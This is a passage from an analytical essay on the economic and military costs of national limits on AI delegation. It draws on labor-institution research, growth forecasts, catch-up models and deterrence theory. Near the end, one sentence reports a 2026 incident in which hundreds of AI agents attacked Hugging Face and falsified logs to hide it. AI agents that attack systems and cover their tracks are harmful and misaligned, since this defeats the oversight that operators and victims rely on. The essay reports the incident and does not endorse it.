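where *R* is revenue, *K* the cost of the equipment, *σ* the share of that cost the firm cannot recover, and *β* the workers' bargaining strength. Take revenue of $150, equipment costing $100 and a *β* of 0.4. If the firm could recover the whole cost of the equipment, the wage is $20 and the owners keep $30. If it could recover only half, the wage is $40 and the owners keep $10. A robot that replaces the worker makes no wage claim, so strong labor institutions give the firm a reason to buy one.

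Presidente's data fit this account. The link between labor-friendly institutions and robots was stronger in industries where firms could recover less of their investment, such as car making. These institutions were also associated with less investment in equipment that needs workers to run it. But his data describe whole industries, and he acknowledges that they cannot prove causation or rule out other explanations.

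The two accounts differ most over what happens to workers. If firms bought robots mainly to escape wage claims, workers' share of income should fall. Van Overbeke found no link between robots and a falling share in more cooperative economies, though robots seemed to reduce it in liberal ones such as the United States. Presidente himself cites work by Filippo Belloc and colleagues in which employee representation increased robot use more where workers and management cooperated well. This favors the cooperative explanation for firms with good labor relations, and the escape motive may matter more elsewhere. In an earlier abstract, Presidente warned that giving workers more bargaining power might reduce their employment opportunities.

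On either explanation, strong worker representation went with more automation. This suggests that a country could adopt a bargaining rule without falling behind, but that the rule might not keep work in human hands.

### How far robots are a guide to AI

A robot is a large investment that a firm must fit into a particular production line. Generative AI often requires only a subscription, and employees may start using it before their managers have a plan. With generative AI, a firm has less money at stake when it bargains, so Presidente's mechanism should be weaker. The firm may also need less help from its staff, which would weaken Van Overbeke's mechanism.

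Evidence from individual firms is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used German data from before the spread of generative AI and found that establishments with a works council had less digital technology on average. But where much of the work was physically demanding, establishments with a works council had more of it. Employees seem to welcome machines that reduce physical strain.

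*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official data on each firm's staff. About 31 percent of firms used established forms of AI such as machine learning, and in 2024 about half used generative AI. After the study controlled for firm size, digital readiness and staff education, the share of employees in a union did not consistently predict adoption of either. However, collective agreements cover most Danish workers, so firms with few union members may still operate under similar rules. The result is therefore some evidence against the claim that unions block AI, but weaker evidence that bargaining has no effect.

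Van Overbeke expects employees to gain from automation as long as production cannot be fully automated. A factory with more robots still needed people to maintain them and do the remaining work, so employers and workers had something to trade. If an AI system can handle every customer call, the company no longer needs the call-center workers' knowledge, and a promise to keep them all is a cost with no return. The record with robots is therefore a fair guide only to AI that changes part of a job, rather than replacing all of it.

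Until then, the case for legal backing is stronger for a bargaining rule than for the other sources of private benefit, because the history of works councils suggests that firms rarely give employees such power voluntarily.

### Benefits that appear only after a failure

Defenders of limits can reply that a comparison of ordinary years misses the limits' main purpose, which is to keep a country able to switch off an AI system that turns out to be dangerous. If the country no longer has people who know how to run its hospitals and tax offices without AI, it may have to keep using the system despite the danger.

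This ability works like insurance. Suppose keeping enough people in practice costs 0.2 percent of national output a year, and each year there is a 1 in 50 chance of a failure that forces the country to stop using AI in those tasks. Such a failure would cost 15 percent of a year's output without trained people and 3 percent with them. The reserve then saves an expected 0.24 percent a year (12 percent divided by 50), slightly more than it costs. But in most years there is no failure, so the reserve saves nothing and a rival without one is richer by 0.2 percent.

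A single firm has little reason to pay for a reserve of trained staff. If every bank uses the same AI system and it fails, one bank with trained staff cannot process everybody's loans, and the government may rescue the others anyway. The benefit goes to the public, so securing it probably requires a law or public funding. This benefit increases support for the rule more among voters than among investors, who may still prefer a country without the reserve.

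The benefit of reviewing each decision shrinks as AI improves, but the value of being able to reverse course may not. Failures may become rarer, yet each one could do more damage if people have handed over more of the work and forgotten more about how to do it.

But anyone can claim that a reserve would save a lot in a disaster that hasn't happened. The expected saving depends on the chance of failure, which no one can estimate well for systems that change every few months. If that chance were 1 in 500 in the example, the expected saving would be only 0.024 percent a year, and the reserve would cost about eight times what it was worth. A government can at least test whether the reserve works, for example by switching off the AI in a tax office for a day and seeing whether the staff can still assess a return.

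### How close each form comes to a pure cost

An approval rule for large numbers of routine decisions comes closest to giving nothing back. Where the AI is better than the reviewer, the rule can even do harm, because a bank, for example, would be paying officers who make its decisions worse. If the officers only click through the files, the rule adds little expense but achieves nothing. An approval rule does much better when it covers a small number of decisions that are hard to undo, such as the demolition of a building, because a delay does little harm and a mistake would be permanent.

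Reserving a task for people gives more back, because it keeps them in practice, leaves room for beginners and preserves the ability to do without the AI. But those benefits stay about the same size while the gain given up grows with every improvement in AI, so reserving a task can easily produce a larger net loss than a useless approval rule. Reserving only part of the work, such as one procedure in ten, would keep much of the benefit while giving up about a tenth of the gain.

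Of these limits, a bargaining rule is the least like a pure loss. Employees' cooperation can make the new system work better, and the forgone gain can be small, though partly because the rule may limit very little. Workers with enough power can still use it to win a real limit. According to Equitable Growth, the 2023 contract at the delivery company UPS bars new technologies, including driverless vehicles, that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce. That ban runs only until 2028.

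## How large and how fast the forgone gains could be

The labor record is a useful guide to limits on AI only if the forgone gain stays near what countries have tolerated before. The largest credible estimate of such a forgone gain so far is 3.4 percent of GDP, for the French laws on firms with 50 or more employees. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen forecasts for AI, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

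### Why the ordinary forecasts differ tenfold

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) estimates the gain from AI by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving per task. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) takes this method from an earlier version of that paper, splits the calculation into four factors and uses different values for three of them.

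| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Product: productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The first row makes the most difference. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether language models could save a lot of time on particular tasks. Aghion and Bunel rely on a study of the abilities jobs require, which finds far more exposure to AI. But that study counts tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume weighting would change little.

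Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the second row, because a ten-year forecast shouldn't assume that AI never gets cheaper. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would profit from using it in only 23 percent of suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel expect the share to reach about half within ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year.

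On the third row, Acemoglu worries that even 27 percent is too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings where a good decision depends on context, which would bring his estimate below 0.53 percent. But all these experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so both forecasts leave out systems that can work alone for hours.

Aghion and Bunel also looked at earlier technologies. As electric power spread through European industry, labor productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–32. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent when digital technology spread after 1995, then fell to 1.0 percent after 2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for about a decade. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*,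 attribute an estimate of 1.5 points to Aghion and Bunel, which is slightly more than any estimate in their note. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 points in 2023.

In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) also count AI's effect on the production of knowledge, such as software and research, and expect gains of up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. They think AI will raise growth sooner than steam did, because steam engines took about a century to reach 4 percent of GDP and software production is already that large in some economies. They also argue that the effect is visible in American statistics, where software accounted for half of labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. But that figure covers all software, and few firms used generative AI for most of those years.

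The gain also depends on what a country produces. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) expect gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialize in finance and information technology. Their estimates for several other G7 countries are up to 50 percent smaller, so those countries would forgo less under a limit.

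Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) come close to estimating the forgone gain from a limit directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, they put Europe's gain from AI at about 1 percent over five years, and their later article *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* gives 1.1 percent. If European rules on occupations, AI safety and privacy halved exposure to AI in the work they cover, Europe would lose over 30 percent of this gain, or roughly 0.3 percent of output. That is a tenth of the estimate for the French laws. The halving is an assumption, and the rest of the calculation follows Acemoglu. If the gain were as large as in Aghion and Bunel's middle case, losing 30 percent of it would lower output by about 1 percent over the same five years.

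### Growth when AI does the research

Growth forecasts above 10 percent a year assume that AI eventually does nearly all work. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over tasks that need more and more computing. As long as some tasks require people, the number of workers limits output. Once machines can do everything, output can grow as fast as the economy builds more machines. According to Cunningham, if full automation takes twenty years, growth in this model reaches about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, produces 30 percent growth by 2035 with its default settings.

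Automated research could speed this up further. Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, and the first such doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and progress slows down, even though machines do all the research. Nobody has observed fully automated research for long enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

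A common objection to these models is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI makes nine tenths of a research project a thousand times faster but the remaining tenth, the experiments, takes as long as before, the whole project becomes less than ten times faster. Aghion and Bunel give the example of new materials, where AI has suggested millions of candidates that laboratories must still test.

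GATE also implies investment on a scale nobody has attempted. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, a quarter of world output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, puts actual spending on cloud infrastructure that year at roughly $410 billion. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

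These objections make 30 percent growth by 2035 unlikely. They are less persuasive against later growth of 5 or 10 percent, which would still be far outside the experience of any country with strong labor institutions.

A country that kept human loan officers but let its laboratories automate would give up savings in its banks but keep much of the extra growth, since the acceleration in these models comes from research and from building machines. The loss might grow, because work that improves slowly tends to take up a rising share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. If the models are right, a country would give up far more by limiting automated research, which is the limit that people who fear losing control of AI have most reason to want.

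### One-time losses, growth gaps and delays

A dismissal law that lowers output by 3.4 percent leaves a rival without the law about 3.5 percent richer, and the gap then stays the same. If the rival instead gains *r* percent on the country every year, its relative output after *t* years is

(1 + *r*/100)^*t*

The table gives the rival's output as a multiple of the country's own, starting from equality.

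| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 3.4% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Rival gains 0.5% a year | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Rival gains 2% a year | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| Rival gains 10% a year | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |

The smallest of these growth gaps adds up to more than the cost of the French laws within seven years, and the largest does so in under five months. Bontadini and colleagues forecast that the United States will grow 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Europe, which would put it about 15 percent further ahead after twenty years. They do not attribute this difference to limits on AI.

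A growth gap can also end. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from adopting AI in ordinary production to stop once the whole economy has adopted it, though new ideas might raise growth permanently. Suppose AI adds 0.68 points a year for ten years and then nothing. A rival that adopts it at the start ends up about 7 percent richer than a country that never does. If the country instead starts five years late, the rival's lead is about 3.4 percent from year 5 to year 10 and disappears by year 15. A temporary limit would then cost about as much as the French laws, but only until the country caught up.

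Delay is more expensive if growth continues. Suppose two countries grow at the same rate *g*, but one adopts everything *L* years after the other. The leader's output is then always

(1 + *g*)^*L*

times the follower's. With a five-year delay, the ratio is 1.16 if growth is 3 percent a year and 2.49 if it is 20 percent. It does not widen over time, because the follower grows just as fast and reaches every level of output five years later. This overstates the cost of most limits, since a real limit would delay only some of the sources of growth.

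The danger is that growth may accelerate after a government has chosen its delay. If the leader's growth rises from 3 to 20 percent, its output climbs from 1.16 to 2.49 times the delayed country's over the next five years, even if the limit has not changed. Voters also care about more than output. If wages fell by 85 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's model, people who live on wages could prefer the slower country unless the faster one shared its gains.

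### AI capabilities and economic output in 2026

Labor institutions usually change over years or decades, and even the UPS contract that restricts new technology runs for five years.

AI systems change much faster. METR, an organization that tests them, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected recent values downward by up to 20 percent. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80 percent success rate.

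If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double fifteen times during a five-year contract. AI that could complete tasks that take a person one hour at the start would be able to complete tasks that take about sixteen working years by the end.

METR's figures have become harder to interpret as systems have improved. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. The tasks are also mostly in software and have clear criteria for success. An employer would still need someone to find the failures of a system that succeeds half the time.

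So far, output has risen much less than these capabilities. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. There was no corresponding increase in downloads, so writing code is evidently only part of producing software that people want.

National figures don't show a dramatic change either. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American labor productivity grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend. Even if AI caused all of the extra growth, which is unlikely, the effect would be within the range of the ordinary forecasts.

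In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a capability from building products with it and from changing how organizations work. They say people and institutions limit how fast organizations can change, however quickly the technology improves. The history of electricity fits this view. As Aghion and Bunel describe it, machines in early electrified factories still stood along a central shaft, as they had in water-powered mills. The large gains came roughly thirty years after the invention, when small motors let owners place each machine where the work required it.

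AI might spread faster than electricity did, because many firms can start using it with the computers they already own. Cette and colleagues cite evidence that firms have adopted it faster than earlier technologies of similar scope. AI agents may also become good enough to do some of the reorganizing themselves. The evidence up to September 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than forecasts of explosive growth, but it is a weak guide to what much more capable systems will do in the 2030s.

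Slow diffusion reduces the losses from limits, because a country loses nothing by prohibiting delegation of a task that firms would not yet delegate anyway. It also gives governments time to see how large the forgone gain is becoming.

Existing labor rules may also slow AI adoption. Using data on 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025, Cette and colleagues found that strict hiring and firing rules went with lower AI adoption in industries with high staff turnover. They acknowledge that job protection can also encourage the training that AI requires, and the association they found doesn't prove that the rules reduced adoption. But if strict rules do delay adoption, a country could forgo more output under a dismissal law than it did in past decades, even if the law itself hasn't changed, and the law's survival so far would be weaker evidence that it will last.

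### Whether a late adopter can catch up

A country that lifts its limit after five years can probably get good AI systems quickly, because it would not have to reinvent the technology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed the best commercial models fairly closely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. That gap is hard to convert into months, and developers could stop releasing open-weight models.

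Computing capacity may take longer to obtain. Sytsma reports that data centers take 1.25 to 5.5 years to build, and chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years. The country could rent capacity abroad in the meantime, if foreign owners had any to spare.

Learning how to use the systems would probably take the longest. In the European data, the obstacles most closely associated with low adoption were a poor fit with a firm's existing processes and a lack of data or expertise, which downloading a model does not solve. These obstacles have become more important since 2021, while concerns about cost, law and privacy have become less important.

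A late adopter can copy solutions that others found by trial and error, much as an owner who built a factory in 1925 could plan it around electric motors from the start. The type of limit the country had also matters, because firms under an approval or bargaining rule still work with AI and learn what it does well. If the law reserves a task for people, firms get that practice only if it allows trials.

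Sytsma's model shows when these advantages of the leader fade and when they last. It follows two blocs, a leader and a follower. In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and capital moves quickly. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI technology and *z* the gap in how much they use it. After the leader's head start ends, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = −0.2*x* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* − 0.2*z*

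The illustrative values of 0.2 mean that each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, because the follower copies and invests. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and *ρ* measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The lead fades if *β* × *ρ* is below 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. With both at 0.1, the lead shrinks by about 10 percent a year. With both at 0.3, it grows by about 10 percent a year, even though no AI system directly speeds up its own development.

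A limit on AI delegation would push steadily on *z*. Suppose it adds 2 percent a year to the gap in use. With weak feedback, the rival's income lead levels off at about 22 percent, and half of it disappears within about seven years after the country lifts the limit. With strong feedback, the lead keeps growing even after the limit is lifted, so a temporary limit permanently lowers the country's income relative to its rival's.

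Sytsma ran fuller versions of the model thousands of times with random settings. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In many others, the leader became 100 times richer within twenty years, and 96 percent of those cases involved self-reinforcing AI progress. In the runs that diverged without reaching that point, the leader ended up about 30 percent richer on average.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the setting for self-reinforcing progress evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and progress reinforces itself at any value above zero, so more than 60 percent of the runs started with the feature most likely to produce a runaway lead. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that each bloc makes only one good, which leaves no room for comparative advantage. Sytsma shows that a lasting lead remains possible if AI only partly substitutes for people, though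 the lead would probably develop differently.

The results on timing are more useful for a country with a limit. Sytsma tested a follower that acts only once the leader is five times richer. A medium-strength attempt to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6 percent with it. A country with a limit on delegation would more likely start by lifting the limit, which Sytsma did not test. Waiting would still be risky, because by then the rival's lead might sustain itself. Sytsma recommends watching how fast rivals expand their use of AI, how much of their gains they invest in hardware and how much they learn from use.

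### The range in which the labor record is a guide

The table below applies four growth forecasts to two hypothetical limits on AI delegation. Under one, a country loses 30 percent of the gain from AI, as in Misch and colleagues' calculation, and under the other it loses all of it. The last row compares growth of 18 percent a year with AI to 2 percent without it.

| Forecast | Growth added by AI (points a year) | Output lost after ten years, limit gives up 30% of the gain | Output lost after ten years, limit gives up all of it |
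|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, middle case | 0.68 | 2% | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, comparison with electricity | 1.3 | 4% | 12% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 16 | 34% | 77% |

The labor record is a fair guide for losses of up to about 3 or 4 percent, roughly the loss from the French laws. If AI adds around 1 percentage point a year or less, the loss from a limit that gives up a third of the gain stays within this range for about a decade, and for longer if adoption then stops producing gains.

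For forgone gains between roughly 4 and 20 percent, the record is only suggestive. Income per head in the richer European economies is more than 20 percent below the American level, partly because Europeans work fewer hours, and most of these countries have kept distinctive labor institutions anyway. A rich country can therefore tolerate a large gap, but labor rules explain only part of this one, and voters can blame it on many other things. Voters could more easily blame a limit on AI if it were the obvious cause. Investors might also leave before voters objected, since in the earlier model of capital flight a forgone gain above 9.5 percent drove capital out.

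Losses above 20 percent have no precedent in the labor record, and how fast a country reaches that point matters as much as the size of the loss. If a rival gains 2 percent a year because of the limit, the country falls 20 percent behind in about eleven years, which leaves time for two or three elections and a change of policy. If the rival gains 10 percent a year, the country falls that far behind in a little over two years.

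## Whether military competition changes the answer

A limit on AI delegation that makes a country poorer than its rivals also leaves it with less to spend on defense. If countries only traded with each other, lost income would be the only penalty, and voters could keep the limit for as long as they were willing to accept that loss. But a military rival can threaten to attack unless the country gives up territory, an ally or the limit itself, so the country may lose the limit even if voters would still accept the lower income.

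Japan faced both economic and military pressure. From the 1630s its rulers strictly limited foreign trade and travel, and they kept those limits for over two hundred years while western Europe grew much richer. The policy ended after the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Twenty years later, a new government was conscripting soldiers and importing Western industry.

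Most countries are far weaker than the strongest military powers and still keep their own laws, because nobody is threatening to invade them. Uruguay could not fight off Brazil, but it sets its own labor rules. A loss of relative strength matters most to a country with a hostile neighbor, or to a great power with a rival of similar size.

Such a country could try to keep up by spending a larger share of its output on defense. Suppose it and a rival start with equal output and each spend 3 percent. If the rival gains 2 percent a year on it, the rival's output will be 1.49 times the country's after twenty years, and the country must spend about 4.5 percent to match it. If the rival gains 10 percent a year, the country must spend about 20 percent. The United States spent about 9 percent during the Vietnam War, so the first burden is bearable and the second would be extreme in peacetime. Both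 figures assume that a dollar buys the same military strength in each country, which would be too optimistic if the rival's AI designed better weapons.

### The claim that states must adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to make states adopt AI early and aggressively, because the first state to use it in war, economic planning and diplomacy may gain an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the argument in more detail. No authority stands above states, so each one looks after its own security and tries to preserve its relative power. That power used to rest on wealth and population. Once AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn capital into labor, and its power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has for running them.

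Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps because its AI had located every submarine and mobile launcher.

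No state has yet gained either advantage from AI, so this argument is about what might happen. It also does not recommend unlimited delegation. Hendrycks and colleagues want militaries to integrate AI carefully into command, and they count meaningful human control among the hard problems. Alexandr Wang, one of the three co-authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

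Even if states must adopt AI in their armed forces, they may not have to adopt it in their banks.

### A limit that exempts defense

The European Union's AI Act separates military from civilian AI by excluding systems that armies, security services or their contractors use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A member state could therefore require a loan officer to sign every refusal while setting no limit on what its air force delegates to AI.

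Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that such an exemption is enough. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, adds most to the power of the country that spreads it through the most industries, which may not be the country that invented it. Before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more by using machines to make standardized parts in many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers more widely. Ding attributes much of the difference to the American education system, which trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to a particular factory or office.

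Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) applies the argument to armed forces, using electricity as its main case. They expect technologies like electricity to change warfare slowly and in many areas at once, and to favor militaries that can draw on strong civilian industry.

Ding's history rests on a few cases, and the United States also had a larger home market than Germany or Japan. But if he is right, limiting civilian AI delegation could weaken a country's military even if the military is fully exempt. Lower tax revenue is the easiest effect to offset, as long as the gap between the country and its rival stays moderate.

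Military research is harder to separate from civilian research. A military drone needs batteries, chips and image recognition that come largely from civilian firms, so a military laboratory exempt from limits on AI would still have to wait for its suppliers. If AI speeds up research as much as the more dramatic growth models assume, limiting its use in civilian research would reduce military strength more than any other limit. A limit on AI in hospitals or schools would have much less effect.

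In a long war, industrial capacity matters more than prototypes. A factory that has never let AI plan its production may struggle to double its output of shells when fighting starts, even if the government suspends its limit on AI delegation that day. The government could exempt defense suppliers in advance, but many of them, such as makers of bearings and circuit boards, sell mostly to civilian customers.

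Trained people may take longest to replace. Armies recruit many technicians who learned their skills in civilian jobs, and if civilian firms seldom use AI, fewer recruits will know how it fails. Rules that reserve tasks for people would do more damage here than approval or bargaining rules, and would also make it harder for firms to catch up.

A government would also have to decide which uses count as defense. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way. A freight company that carries some army supplies could claim that its entire routing system counts as defense.

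These problems are serious for limits on AI in research, manufacturing and logistics, but they hardly arise for criminal courts, care homes and schools, which supply little that an army needs. A country could reserve criminal judgments for human judges and lose almost no military strength. The argument that civilian limits weaken the military therefore fails for much of the work that is also sheltered from trade.

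### American protection and the labor record

The history of labor institutions provides little evidence about military competition, because the United States protected the best-known coordinated economies, Japan and West Germany. Japan signed a security treaty with the United States in 1951, West Germany joined NATO in 1955, and both relied on American nuclear weapons. The rich countries with looser labor rules, such as the United States and Britain, were their allies, and their main military rival, the Soviet Union, was poorer. So neither Japan nor West Germany had to keep a costly labor rule while a hostile state without one grew richer and stronger.

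Countries under American protection still paid for their own defense. West Germany kept a conscript military of nearly half a million and spent around 3 percent of its output on defense in the 1970s and 1980s, though Japan spent only about 1 percent. Sweden stayed outside NATO until 2024 and built its own fighter aircraft, which shows that strong labor institutions are compatible with a serious military. But Sweden benefited from the American forces that deterred the Soviet Union, and it secretly cooperated with NATO.

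A military protector may also object to the labor institutions of the country it protects. In 1948, Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, suspended the parts of a Hesse works council law that gave employees a say in business decisions. The suspension lasted until 1950, and West Germany passed national codetermination laws soon afterwards, so American influence delayed codetermination but did not prevent it.

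NATO's European members, Japan, South Korea and Australia could rely on American protection in a similar way today, but they would have to contribute in return. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise spending on defense and related items to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. The United States might also ask its allies to buy compatible AI systems or to match the speed of its forces. If American units let AI select targets but Danish units need an officer to approve each one, the Danish units will slow down a joint operation.

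An ally such as the United States could also object to civilian limits, since they would reduce its AI companies' sales. VOA reports that Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A government that depends on American protection would find it harder to ignore an American complaint, even about a rule that is not global, such as a Danish rule about Danish loans.

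The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them. The labor record is therefore most encouraging for middle-sized American allies and much less encouraging for these two countries, whose companies build the most capable AI systems.

### When armies needed citizens

Military competition has sometimes strengthened workers. Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers who needed soldiers and taxes had to bargain with the people who supplied them, and that these bargains produced many of the rights citizens now have. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly to explain why states invested in public education and extended the vote.

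German works councils fit this argument closely. In December 1916, the government wanted to compel men to work in war industries and needed the unions' support. The law that introduced compulsory labor also required workers' committees in war-related firms with more than 50 employees. Germany made works councils a general legal requirement in 1920. In Sweden, which stayed out of the war but had begun universal conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle".

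If Tilly is right, many labor institutions developed while security competition benefited ordinary people, because a state that wanted a large and willing army had to offer its population something in return. Automated forces could end that benefit. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that no government can safely antagonize them too much. They compare a state that no longer needs its citizens to governments funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

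This is a problem for the defense exemption. A country that automates its army while limiting AI in its banks becomes safer from foreign rivals, but its government loses one of its oldest reasons to respect its citizens, which is that it needs them to fight. The civilian limit would partly make up for this by keeping more people in work, so the government would still depend on their taxes.

The effect could be slow. Germany suspended conscription in 2011 without abolishing its works councils or welfare state, so rights can outlast the mass armies that helped create them. But the German government still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers, and AI could reduce that need too. Armies also still need people. Ukraine lowered its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024, even though both sides were already using enormous numbers of drones.

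### Deterrence and unreliable weapons

Nuclear weapons weaken the connection between relative wealth and security. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which the side that cares more may accept a higher risk.

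AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together without a realistic test. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all would work in only 37 percent of attempts. The enemy could also respond by hiding its weapons better or smuggling some into the attacker's cities.

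Deterrence is much less useful against pressure short of invasion. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war because a cyberattack has shut down its banks. Hendrycks and colleagues have this gap in mind when they describe subnuclear dominance. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection as Fearon that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government might therefore abandon its limits because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

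Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers, to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give a rival dominance. A country with strict limits could also slow its rival this way, without matching it. But it would need very capable hackers, and an attack on a data center could start a war.

Armies also have military reasons to limit delegation, since a weapon that misidentifies its target can kill their own soldiers or widen a war. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that rivalry encourages states and companies to cut corners on safety. In one 2026 break-in, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

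The case for human approval is strong for major strikes, because a few minutes' delay usually does less harm than attacking the wrong country. It is weaker for defending a ship against incoming missiles, which can leave a person no time to decide. Navies automated parts of that task decades ago. China's military also wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization. Liao told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations.

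### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could relieve some of the pressure by agreeing to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to a race, and it races only if it expects the other to.

Invented payoffs show how this works. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

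4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. Inspections could provide that much confidence. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at any value of *p*, and inspections would help only if the agreement also punished cheating.

Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is unattractive because it could provoke an attack or end with the state losing control of its own system. Those dangers are smaller for ordinary delegation. A country gains a steady advantage, with little risk of catastrophe, if it lets AI plan its freight and its rival does not, so its position is closer to the case with a payoff of 5. Verification would also be harder. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but inspectors could hardly check who approves decisions in millions of offices.

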